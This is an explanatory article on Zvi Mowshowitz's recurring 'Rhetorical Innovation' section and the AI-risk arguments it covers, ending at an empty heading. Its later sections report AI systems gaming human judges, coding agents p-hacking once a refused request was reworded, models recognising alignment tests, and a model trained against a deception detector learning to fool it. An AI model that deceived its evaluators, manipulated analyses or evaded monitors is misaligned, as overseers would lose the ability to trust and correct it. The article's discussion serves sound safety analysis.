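# "Rhetorical Innovation": Zvi Mowshowitz's recurring section on arguments about AI risk

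## What the section is and how it works

"Rhetorical Innovation" is a recurring section of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly posts on artificial intelligence, which he publishes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on the forum LessWrong. In it he collects and answers new arguments, comparisons and turns of phrase about the dangers of advanced AI, from both people who fear those dangers and people who dismiss them. He began using the heading in 2023 and was still using it in November 2026.

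On his blog's introductory page, Zvi Mowshowitz calls himself a journalist with gentler rules towards sources than most, and offers his time as a consultant in New York. He also takes part in the argument about AI risk, and in *AI #12* (May 2023) he told readers that he was writing his first application for an AI safety grant.

In the same issue he estimated, without giving a number, the probability of "doom", the field's shorthand for AI killing everyone or doing something about as bad. Going only by the futures he could foresee, he thought it very high. After allowing for "Knightian uncertainty", the ways he might be wrong about the world that he could not list, he thought it substantially lower but still very high. Elsewhere in *AI #12* he remarked that a 2% chance of extinction would be really good odds, which suggests his own estimate was well above that. Two years later the podcast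 The Cognitive Revolution, introducing its interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, reported that after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 he expected the most advanced AI to arrive modestly later than he had thought, but rated the risk higher. He rated it higher because of American policy on selling chips to China and the bad habits that AI systems were picking up from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

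### The weekly post and its headings

The issues are long. The contents list of *AI #15* (June 2023) has 25 lines, and in February 2026 Mowshowitz had to split one week's material into two posts, the second of which still had 16 headings. He starts with what people can do with current AI and what they have failed to do with it, then moves on to everyday harms and new products, and later to catastrophe and the public argument about it. Rhetorical Innovation is nineteenth in the June 2023 list. Each heading in the contents has a one-line teaser, often a joke. He bolds the parts he most wants people to read and italicizes those he thinks they can skip.

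Two of the neighbouring headings sort people by what they believe. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" is for expressions of alarm. In *AI #11* (May 2023), Mowshowitz used it for an article in the medical journal BMJ, the investor Warren Buffett, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to ban AI that acts in the world but keep AI that only provides knowledge. "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone" is for reassurance and dismissal. Mowshowitz used it in May 2023 for the economist Tyler Cowen and the columnist Megan McArdle, among others. In February 2026 he included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, losing his temper with a biographer who had asked whether humanity was ready for the risks. Some issues also have the heading "People Just Say Things".

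Rhetorical Innovation is meant for arguments themselves and the way people put them, but Mowshowitz applies this rule loosely. In *AI #12* he praised two and a half minutes of television in which the strategist Peter Berezin explained the danger in plain language, and said this was how to talk to most people. He put that comment under "People Are Worried", though it concerns rhetoric. Longer arguments tend to get their own headings. *AI #27* (August 2023) has one called "The Best Defense", on whether good AI can protect people from bad AI. In February 2026 he discussed a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on when a gamble with human survival might be worth taking, under "A Very Bad Paper", directly above Rhetorical Innovation. Anyone who reads only the section will therefore miss some of the main exchanges.

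Ordinary public hostility to AI usually falls outside the section too. In *AI #156 Part 2* (February 2026), Mowshowitz discussed the writer Jasmine Sun's report from Washington on a coalition against AI under a separate heading, "People Really Hate AI". He pointed out that none of the complaints she listed concerned catastrophe, and he thought many of them were imaginary. A reader objected in the comments that Mowshowitz is diplomatic towards the people he believes may kill everyone and scornful towards populists who merely fear for their jobs. The objection has some merit, since in the same post he replies patiently to a discussion of the AI companies' plans but mostly judges the populists' standards of evidence.

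The section is a good guide to who was arguing what in a given week, but it is less reliable for anyone's exact words. Mowshowitz tells readers that he corrects typing errors and capitals in what he quotes, shortens passages, moves paragraph breaks and turns prose into numbered lists. He marks cuts with an ellipsis and some paraphrases with square brackets, but he leaves most changes unmarked and advises readers to check the original where it matters. He also admits that he works too fast to check every fact. The February 2026 post misspells the names of the physicist Michael Nielsen and the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

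### Four terms

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A nuclear war that began through misuse of AI would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if survivors rebuilt. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #12*, complained that people fall back on this distinction as if it were comforting.

*AI #11* has no Rhetorical Innovation heading, but it has a section called "People Would Like To Use Words To Discuss AI Killing Everyone". In it, Mowshowitz wrote that people had first called the subject AI safety, until others took that name for other things, and that "alignment" was going the same way. Having ruled those out, he chose "AI existential risk", which sounded serious to him and seemed hard to misunderstand. He expected any good replacement to get stolen too. One commenter proposed "AI Omnicide Risk" as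 a snappier name.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, defined it much more broadly, as the study of how to build very capable machines whose operation turns out well for the world. A commenter under *AI #11* objected that if the word covers everything that bears on a good outcome, nobody can complain when other people use it for their own concerns. The commenter considered the narrower idea of "intent alignment" more useful. Even the narrow version is harder than it sounds, because an instruction may not match what the person giving it intended, as in Mowshowitz's example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

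*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In *AI #11* Mowshowitz quoted an attempt by a writer named Charbel-Raphael to describe what it would be like, in terms of four properties:

- Speed: people communicate about two words a second, while GPT-4, the leading model of that spring, could take in some fifty pages at once.
- Copying: a person needs twenty years to become competent, whereas anyone who has one capable AI can duplicate it immediately.
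- Memory: a person can hold a ten-digit telephone number in mind, and a machine might hold all of Wikipedia.
- Editing: people cannot rewrite their own brains, but an AI could revise its own code piece by piece and keep a backup in case the change went wrong.

Charbel-Raphael acknowledged that some of the comparisons might be slightly off. All software is fast and easy to copy, even the software in a pocket calculator. These traits become alarming only in a machine that also matches the best people at research, persuasion or planning, because a million copies of it could exist by the next day.

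*Mundane AI* is Mowshowitz's own term for AI at roughly present levels of ability, with its ordinary benefits and harms. He likes this kind of AI, and the first heading in most issues is "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". Some entries there describe everyday uses. *AI #15* quotes a man who discussed his dinner with GPT-4 every night and thought his cooking had improved by 20 or 30 percent. Mowshowitz is not hostile to technology in general, either. In *AI #11*, under the heading "Can We Please Stop Strangling Everything Except AI?", he argued for building more housing and removing pointless regulations, partly because he thought many people wanted to rush AI out of despair at seeing everything else blocked.

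Much of the confusion in the debate comes from the difference between mundane AI and superintelligence. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Matthew Yglesias's remark that many people are optimistic about how AI will turn out because they are pessimistic about how capable it will become, and vice versa. Mowshowitz agreed completely, writing that mundane AI is probably very good on balance, while superintelligence is highly dangerous. Two people can therefore agree about everything a chatbot does today and still reach opposite conclusions, because only one expects it to stay a chatbot. He added that self-described optimists strongly dislike hearing their position called pessimistic, even when the label accurately describes their expectations of AI's capabilities.

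### How an entry works

A full entry begins with a quotation, usually a post on X or a passage from an essay. Mowshowitz then gives a verdict, sometimes in a single line, and follows it with a counter-argument, a qualification or a further point on the same side. If other people have replied to the original post, he may quote their replies and respond to them in the same way.

The last entry in the section of *AI #156 Part 2* has all of these steps. It opens with Wiblin's observation that every leading AI company's stated plan for the critical period is to use AI to make AI safe. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can reliably check whether the AI's proposals are any good. Mowshowitz accepts this as one key problem among several, and adds that the people in charge are easy to fool because they would like the problem to be easy. He then turns to a long post by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence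 Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He says that Bensinger starts from the right intuition but overstates how strict the conditions for success are, and he calls the companies' approach "not a completely hopeless plan".

Mowshowitz corrects Bensinger even though he shares most of Bensinger's fears and could have let the post stand. This suggests that the section isn't just a collection of arguments for one side.

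Mowshowitz also concedes points to people who are less worried about AI. In *AI #12*, under "Other People Are Not Worried", he summarised a paper by Peter Salib, who argued that an AI able to improve itself would have good reason not to, because the improved version would threaten the original much as a smarter AI threatens people. Mowshowitz replied that, for this to hold, the AI would have to want to go on existing, see the improved version as something other than itself, and have a choice about whether to build it. Fear that the successor would not share its goals could also deter it. He called the idea a possible source of hope and said researchers should look into it, but complained that Salib made current safety efforts out to be more sensible than they were.

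Most entries are much slighter than these. In February 2026 the section held seven items:

- a letter that Bensinger was sending to friends and family to explain the state of AI, which Mowshowitz thought a reasonable thing to send;
- Yglesias on how hard it had become to write about anything else, and on the habit of debating present AI when the question is about future AI;
- an essay by Nielsen on the biggest risks, which he recommended as a good account of the basics;
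- an article in *Time* by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson on how poorly prepared governments are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made with AI's help, with which he agreed;
- a comparison of AI to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, of which he thought Tolkien would have approved;
- Al Jazeera's coverage of experts' warnings, which he noted was mainly about jobs and other mundane risks;
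- the exchange over the companies' plans.

Only the last of these develops into a sustained argument. The rest is closer to a reading list with Mowshowitz's assessments. Much of the material is not very innovative, and he said his regular readers would already know most of what was in Nielsen's essay. In an ordinary week, the argument is often less new than the person making it or the place where it appeared.

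### From 2023 to 2026

Mowshowitz was judging arguments by their effect on an audience before he gave the subject its own section. In *AI #11* he wrote that the best single point to raise with most people was probably the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't end up in charge, since many of them understood it at once. By *AI #15*, a month later, Rhetorical Innovation was in the contents, with the teaser "Several good ideas." He opened that issue by saying that two people he respected had published arguments he thought remarkably terrible. He had written detailed replies, then deleted them because he decided they missed the point. He planned to explain the following week why he thought these people were writing such things.

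The section's teaser in *AI #27* was "Some relatively promising attempts." In *AI #44*, around the end of 2023, it was "They are building a religion. They are building it bigger." The February 2026 teaser is about the companies' plans: "The worst possible plan is the best one on the table." The heading also appears in *AI #125*, from July 2025, and *AI #193*, dated 5 November 2026.

The two teasers from the summer of 2023 are about attempts at persuasion, as though the right wording might still be found, while the one from 2026 is about what the AI companies intend to do. Four teasers, some of them jokes, are weak evidence of a change, and the items in the 2026 issue fit it only in part. Bensinger's letter to his family and the Tolkien comparison are still attempts to find persuasive wording, but a few lines below them is a dispute between people who are already persuaded.

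## Arguments that the danger is small or worth accepting

### AI progress is stalling

The simplest argument against worrying about superintelligence is that nobody is close to building it. In November 2024 this looked plausible. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had disappointed the company, especially at coding, and that Google's latest Gemini had also fallen short. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns the patterns of language from huge amounts of text, and scaling it up had produced much of the progress of the previous years. If that no longer worked, the companies would need a new idea, and nobody could predict when they would find one.

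Mowshowitz's best guess that month was "kind of both". He thought pure scaling was hitting a wall, but that companies were finding other ways forward, beginning with OpenAI's o1, a model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers. He saw a substantial chance that progress would get a lot harder. Even if it did, he expected AI to keep improving quickly for a while, and he started a recurring heading, "AI Will Improve a Lot Over Time", because so many people seemed to assume it wouldn't.

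Later events were strong evidence against a stall. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was in the news the same week in 2024, and six leading models had all scored below 2% on it. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. AI soon made progress on other hard mathematics. In 2025 The Cognitive Revolution discussed AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils, and in spring 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #162* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Companies hadn't given up on pre-training either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a new model called Mythos that the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought was probably the product of a larger pre-training run. A leaked draft announcement claimed dramatically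 higher scores for it in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, though Wildeford said it was not yet obvious how much the extra pre-training was worth.

By then Mowshowitz had lost patience with the argument that AI was hitting a wall. In the same issue, under the heading "Heads In The Sand", he wrote that anyone paying even modest attention knew this was false, except in the sense that the Kool-Aid Man, a drink mascot who bursts through walls in advertisements, hits a wall. He also quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the American elites who follow the subject on Twitter had mostly given up the idea, but that it was still the most common view among governments and civil society in middle powers. Ball expected it to return in America the next time a disappointing release gave people an excuse.

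Mowshowitz was right on the facts, but he oversimplified the history. In *AI #162* he said the narrative had come into fashion several times "without justification". In 2024 there was some justification, and he acknowledged it at the time. He even lengthened his own timelines a little after GPT-5 in 2025, although The Cognitive Revolution described that year's progress as on trend. The doubters in 2024 saw that one method was faltering and mistakenly concluded that the whole field was.

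### AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. After the release of GPT-5 brought them a wave of new interest, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who came to agree with them out of disappointment with the model may have misunderstood their thesis.

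*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Its examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, and it says that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". The paper uses the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI. It says that utopians and doomsayers both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, and it rejects that habit.

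The argument rests on how inventions spread. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, divides the process into four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Narayanan, in a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the speed of every stage is limited and expects the full effects to take decades. He also stresses the gap between models and products, since a model's high score on a test does not show that anyone can do useful work with it.

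Second Thoughts contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, that shouldn't happen, because progress comes from a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. A laboratory that shut itself away would lose the experience it needed for the next advance. If they are right, society gets repeated chances to notice and correct problems.

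Mowshowitz was arguing with Narayanan about this before the essay was written. In *AI #15* (June 2023), he quoted Narayanan's remark that AI doesn't take jobs, but people replace jobs using AI. Narayanan's example was American car dealers, who could have been eliminated by the internet but had grown richer than ever thanks to friendly regulation. Mowshowitz granted that power and legal protection matter, but he expected a very high correlation between the jobs AI can do and the jobs it ends up doing. They disagree about diffusion, and three years later neither has had to abandon his position.

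In November 2025 Mowshowitz reported that Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo (the lead author of *AI 2027*) and others had found eleven points of common ground, and he endorsed all eleven. He thought any reasonable person should accept nine of them. Of the other two, one was that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, which he could imagine someone disputing. The other was that AIs should not make important decisions or control critical systems, but he noticed that plenty of people act as if they disagree. For example, Albania had appointed an "AI minister", at least technically, and Sam Altman had talked of OpenAI having the first AI chief executive.

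Mowshowitz and Matthew Yglesias both complain more generally that people answer claims about future AI with facts about present AI. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz added that these people often talk as if nobody else would even adopt the AI that already exists. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who make an explicit forecast and give a mechanism for it, but it does apply to people who use their essay as a slogan. The essay's title encourages that use. A reader in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, pointed out that "normal technology" makes people think of smartphones and autocorrect.

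Yglesias's observation that many optimists about outcomes are pessimists about capability also fits the two authors only loosely, because they expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity. According to another participant in the same discussion, Narayanan thinks general AI will eventually arrive, but later than people expect and after a great deal of real-world use. The participant reported that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The AI agents Mowshowitz described in *AI #162* come close to meeting that condition but don't clearly meet it. He was recommending them for filing taxes and using them for his code, but he still didn't want them writing at length for him.

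The labels are still useful because they separate two views that sound alike. Someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive and be safe has to explain how anyone would control it, while someone who thinks it won't arrive soon needs a second argument if that forecast fails. Calling the second person a pessimist doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and neither does saying that people want it to be right. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal posted online, uses that desire to explain the essay's popularity.

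A better test of the thesis is Mythos, which Anthropic was still holding back when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #162*. The leaked documents showed that Anthropic considered the model far ahead of any other AI at cybersecurity. The company was giving it to security specialists first, and high running costs were also delaying a general release. So diffusion was slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and the delay gave defenders a head start. But the ability already existed when hardly anyone had access to the model. A thief who steals a new tool can use it without the years of reorganisation a hospital would need. Slow diffusion therefore limits AI's benefits more reliably than its dangers, and Mowshowitz's worry about superintelligence is mostly about what one system could do before it had spread.

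### Slowing AI is the greater danger

If AI is like electricity, holding it back keeps people poorer and sicker for longer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. He thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that it isn't alive and so has no goals.

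Andreessen took misuse more seriously. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduced, he agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He denied that a ban could stop them, because plutonium is hard to get but AI consists of mathematics and code, "the easiest material in the world to come by". He ranked China as the greatest danger. According to the extracts in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he believed that the Chinese Communist Party meant to spread its own AI across the world through the networks and apps it already exports. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, summarised his programme as letting companies build as fast as they could, stopping the big ones from writing regulations that shut out rivals, and beating China.

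That June, Mowshowitz decided not to answer the two posts by Andreessen and Tyler Cowen point by point. In the explanation he had promised instead, he suggested that they believe public debate can't handle nuance. On this view, society has one dial for housing, energy, medicine and AI, running from "Boo Progress" to "Yay Progress", and any warning about AI, however careful, turns it toward "Boo Progress". Someone who believes this will cheer for progress everywhere and won't much care whether each argument holds up. As evidence, he quoted Cowen telling the economist Robin Hanson in March 2020 that "only a very blunt set of messages" could get through during the pandemic.

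He accepted a good deal of this. If he controlled such a dial, he wrote, he would turn it all the way up, AI included, and accept the risk that this would kill everyone. He reasoned that a richer and more hopeful society would make saner choices about AI. But he didn't think the dial was all that mattered. During the pandemic people had slowly become more sensible about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors, and he credited those who kept insisting on the details. He proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for progress in other fields, and the enthusiasts would stop dismissing the risk in public.

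The essay is generous to Andreessen, but it does not refute his arguments. Mowshowitz complains in it about Bulverism, which is explaining why an opponent holds a belief without showing that the belief is false, yet his own theory is a kinder version of this. He offers no direct evidence that Andreessen thinks in terms of a dial, and asks to be told if he is wrong.

Andreessen's claim about goals fails as he put it, because a chess program isn't alive and still steers every game towards checkmate. The comparison with plutonium is also less convincing now. Code is easy to copy, but the most capable models need huge numbers of scarce chips, and Andreessen himself discusses a coming "supply crunch in compute" in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview reposted by his firm, a16z. In the same interview he argues that utopians and doomers both expect change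 to come too fast, because eight billion people are slow to absorb anything. That view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it weakens the urgency of his 2023 argument. If the world takes decades to absorb AI, a few months' caution at the frontier should do little harm.

Competition with China is the hardest part of the case to answer. Mowshowitz agrees with some of this argument. After the 2024 election he wrote that policies to slow China's AI also suited people worried about extinction. He objected to using China as a reason for recklessness or for refusing international agreements. Whether he or his opponents are right depends on whether anybody could control the winning system, because it matters little which country builds a system that nobody can control.

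More recent versions of the argument concern particular rules, and Mowshowitz has answered them under headings on policy and forecasting. In November 2025 OpenAI said that present-day AI should spread everywhere with minimal new regulation. For superintelligence, it proposed that government agencies act directly when needed, without new laws. Mowshowitz observed that a cynic could read this as an argument against regulation in all circumstances, since it treats rules as unnecessary for a normal technology and ineffective for an abnormal one.

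In February 2026 the White House opposed an AI bill in Utah. An official objected that it resembled SB 53, a California law that critics said burdened American companies competing with China. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly backwards, because the usual complaint about state laws is that companies will face fifty different ones, and a bill that duplicated California's would add little. He listed what was new in the bill, including child-protection plans for services with a million monthly users and broader protection for whistleblowers, and conceded that it was fair to object to a quarterly report written specially for Utah. This reply works better than his 2023 essay because he takes the stated reason at face value and checks it against the bill.

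### A large risk for a much longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for haste from a person-affecting point of view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He writes that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His argument doesn't rely on competition with China or on contempt for people who worry about AI risk. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had ended by naming the reduction of existential risk as humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view.

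The basic calculation is short. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, which is world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability *x*, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and this exceeds 40 as long as

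*x* < 1 − (expected years without superintelligence ÷ expected years with it) = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year afterwards were worth two of today's, the 40 in the fraction would be halved and the limit would rise to almost 99%.

He also considers options between launching now and never. In these later versions, safety research lowers the risk over time, so waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Launching immediately is usually best when the starting risk is low. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and never launching is best only if the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatience favors launching sooner. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens the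 delay.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many cases he therefore prefers to hurry to that point and pause there for some months or a few years. A much longer wait could make sense if other medicine were about to slow ageing drastically. In one of his examples, a 90% fall in age-related decline, expected within five years, might justify waiting fifty years.

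The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this accelerationism and said it was abhorrent in present circumstances. Mowshowitz headed his discussion "A Very Bad Paper". His main objection was that Bostrom had asked the wrong question, since the calculation gives no value to anyone not yet born. He cited a reader's example that, by the same logic, humanity should accept universal infertility in return for one extra second of life for everybody now alive. For anyone who cares whether there are future generations, this is a decisive objection to using the paper to set policy, though it doesn't dispute the arithmetic.

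He also thought the figure of 1,400 years made no sense in context and had helped Bostrom reach the answer he wanted. This matters less than he implies. Keeping the 40 years fixed and changing only the other number in Bostrom's rule gives:

| Expected years if superintelligence goes well | Highest risk that still lengthens expected life |
|---|---|
| 1,400 (Bostrom's main case) | 97% |
| 140 | 71% |
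| 60 (Bostrom's modest case) | 33% |
| 44 | 9% |

Even if the lifespan figure were off by a factor of ten, the limit would still horrify most people. The problem is counting only years of life.

Another of Mowshowitz's points supports this, perhaps more than he noticed. He cited a poll in which a majority would accept only a risk below 1%. By Bostrom's rule, a limit of 1% makes sense only for someone who expects to gain less than five months. The respondents may have doubted that they would gain the promised centuries, but it is at least as likely that they cared about other things. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made that objection directly, arguing that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Mowshowitz's remaining argument, that hardly anyone spends money on anti-ageing research, is weaker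 because the low spending suggests that people place little value on extra years or doubt the research, and is little evidence of whether they value the unborn.

Bostrom replied to critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working out separately. He added that the 97% figure concerns only when life expectancy rises, and that he did not mean such a risk was acceptable. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that other important factors would affect the best timing overall, and that he had put off an analysis from the impersonal perspective, which "might never get done".

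Mowshowitz answered that Bostrom must have known how people would read the paper. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bostrom had buried its assumptions. Bostrom replied by pointing to the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He has the stronger case against Habryka, since he also states the restriction in the abstract and again before the first model. But Mowshowitz's complaint about presentation is fair to the extent that Bostrom writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", without repeating there that he doesn't hold the view on which this depends.

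### The cruxes

Mowshowitz's disagreement with Andreessen depends most on how capable AI becomes. If AI levels off before it can outthink people, Mowshowitz disagrees little with Andreessen, since both want ordinary technology to advance faster. AI progress since 2024 has made that levelling off harder to count on.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that offices and hospitals will take decades to change but wrong about how much warning a laboratory will give. Bostrom's timetable also depends on speed, because the best length of delay changes with how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

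Better forecasts could settle both of those questions, but not whose interests count. Someone who gives real weight to people not yet born can accept every figure in Bostrom's paper and still refuse the operation.

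## Disputes among people who accept the danger

People who agree that superintelligence might kill everyone can still disagree sharply about what to do. Mowshowitz took part in two such arguments in 2026. In February he discussed the AI companies' plan to have AI solve the alignment problem for them. In November he argued about whether a company that takes the danger seriously should stop building AI even if its rivals carry on. Whether it should stop depends a good deal on whether the companies' plan would work.

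### Having AI do the alignment research

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and human researchers work slowly. AI companies hope that systems that are good at research but not yet dangerous will do much of the work, and that each generation will help align the next. On the most favorable view, the first of these systems only has to be trustworthy enough to make its successor a little better aligned than itself.

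The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny call this hope the "Basin of Good Deference", where deference means letting AI decide. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them in *AI #156 Part 2*, under the heading "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" rather than in Rhetorical Innovation. The hope is that an AI that started out trustworthy enough would use its growing abilities to become wiser and more trustworthy, correcting its small faults along the way, just as a ball dropped anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom. Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like this is real, but they don't know how it would work or how easily an AI could get there. If it isn't real, people could still defer to AI on other tasks, but not on making AI more worthy of deference, and they would need a different long-term plan.

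Mowshowitz thinks we basically have to aim for this target. He thinks holding alignment at its present level won't be enough, so it has to get stronger as the systems change. He cites the best human beings as a sort of existence proof, since they try to be good, try to become better at it, and become more committed to this the longer they reflect. That is encouraging, but people share a biology and an upbringing that AI lacks, and nobody has seen how a good person would turn out after becoming a thousand times more capable. His practical argument is stronger. He sees no other strategy that could possibly work and that anyone could actually try without more coordination and will than he observes.

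Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. Yudkowsky objects that this won't produce good alignment research, because developers have no scoring method that ranks good research above bad. If people do the scoring, he argues, the AI learns to write whatever fools them best.

His example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who according to Yudkowsky believes that an AI will avoid instrumental convergence as long as nobody makes it "monomaniacal". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power and avoid being shut down. For example, an AI that runs a port and an AI that proves theorems both do better with more computers, and both fail if someone turns them off. Yudkowsky expects Amodei to give high marks to any AI that tells him his theory is right.

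One proposed remedy is to have two AIs debate a proposal in front of a human judge. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge might notice errors he would have missed alone. Yudkowsky replies that the winner will be whichever debater says what the judge wants to hear. He cites a $50,000 essay contest from 2022 in which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy invited people to change its mind about AI, then gave its awards to essays arguing that risks were lower and timelines longer. He adds that if debate before human judges reliably found the truth, nobody would ever lose a space probe at launch.

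The contest is weak evidence, because the awards show bias only if the winning essays were wrong. The lost space probes show that expert review sometimes fails, but not that it is useless. But Yudkowsky's main point doesn't depend on either example. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, because each step either follows or doesn't. An alignment proposal is partly a prediction about how a machine cleverer than its judges will behave in situations that haven't arisen, and nobody has a comparable way to check that prediction. Rocket engineers can also study the wreckage and try again, which may not be possible if such a machine is misaligned.

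In the same issue, Mowshowitz covered an experiment that illustrates the worry. Andy Hall's team gave AI coding agents real data from published studies that had found no effect, and pressed them to produce significant results. Claude and GPT-5 refused, and Claude called the request a form of scientific fraud. The team then asked for the upper bound of plausible estimates and described the task as "responsible uncertainty quantification". Both models searched through hundreds of ways of analysing the data and chose the most impressive, in some cases tripling the size of the effect. A company that badly wants good news about alignment could get it from an AI much the same way, without anyone intending to cheat.

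### Bensinger's two conditions

Vasia, another participant in the February exchange, was less worried about whether an AI could devise a good alignment plan than about whether it would care to. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, and said the companies are gambling on two things at once with hardly any way to check either.

The first is timing, because AI has to become able to solve alignment well before it is capable enough for power-seeking and instrumental convergence to cause trouble. This may be difficult, since solving alignment probably takes a deep understanding of how AI systems and their overseers behave, which would also help an AI trying to escape control.

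The second is aim, meaning that when developers train or ask an AI to "do AI alignment work", it has to do the work they intended. Experts disagree widely about what that work is, and researchers easily mistake other things for progress.

Bensinger illustrates why the second condition doesn't follow from the first by imagining someone who finds a machine in the desert that seems to grant wishes. Even if the finder knows that it understands English and doesn't seek power, it could still be one of thousands of possible machines that do something else, which has only coincided with granting wishes so far. And even if this machine really does grant wishes, a later, more capable version might not. So a company could rule out every rebellious AI and still end up with one that does the wrong thing.

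Mowshowitz thinks Bensinger makes these conditions too strict, and that this matters a lot in practice, because the companies don't have to solve the whole problem before any power-seeking appears. They are counting on temporary fixes to hold off the worst until somebody finds a full solution. Mowshowitz believes this leaves them some slack, "although far less than most people think".

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the slack helps. Suppose the plan takes ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins it. All ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If researchers catch and repair half of all failures in time, the chance of a ruinous failure at each step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%.

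Unlike the steps in the example, real ones wouldn't be independent, because the same AI might carry out several of them, and later steps would involve more capable systems and probably more risk. Most importantly, the example leaves out failures that nobody can detect. If one failure in five is undetectable, a 1% risk remains at every step however careful the researchers are, and the plan's chance of success can't rise above 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If nearly all failures are undetectable, repairs hardly help. Nobody could trust the original 95% either, since researchers couldn't count these failures when estimating it.

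The main question in this dispute is whether people can tell sound alignment work from work that only looks sound, while mistakes are still survivable. One useful test would plant subtle flaws in alignment proposals and check whether human judges find them, with or without debating AIs. If the judges kept finding them as the AIs grew more capable, Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker.

Better scores on alignment tests are weaker evidence of alignment when models can recognize the tests. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, noted in February that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made very significant gains on these tests over the past year. Bronson Schoen, who had helped test models for scheming, replied that if a test doesn't account for models recognizing it, scores will keep improving by default.

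Tools that look inside a model might reveal failures that don't show in its answers, but they can also go wrong. The research group FAR.AI trained a model while penalising it whenever a detector reading its internal activity found signs of deception. Some versions of the model became honest and some deceived openly, while others learned to fool the detector. The team reliably got honest behaviour when it used a larger penalty and limited how far training could change the model. Mowshowitz still thinks developers should never train this way. He objected that FAR.AI had tried it only in a narrow test, on models no larger than Llama-3-70B, and that such training teaches a model to get around the detector meant to catch it.

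### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

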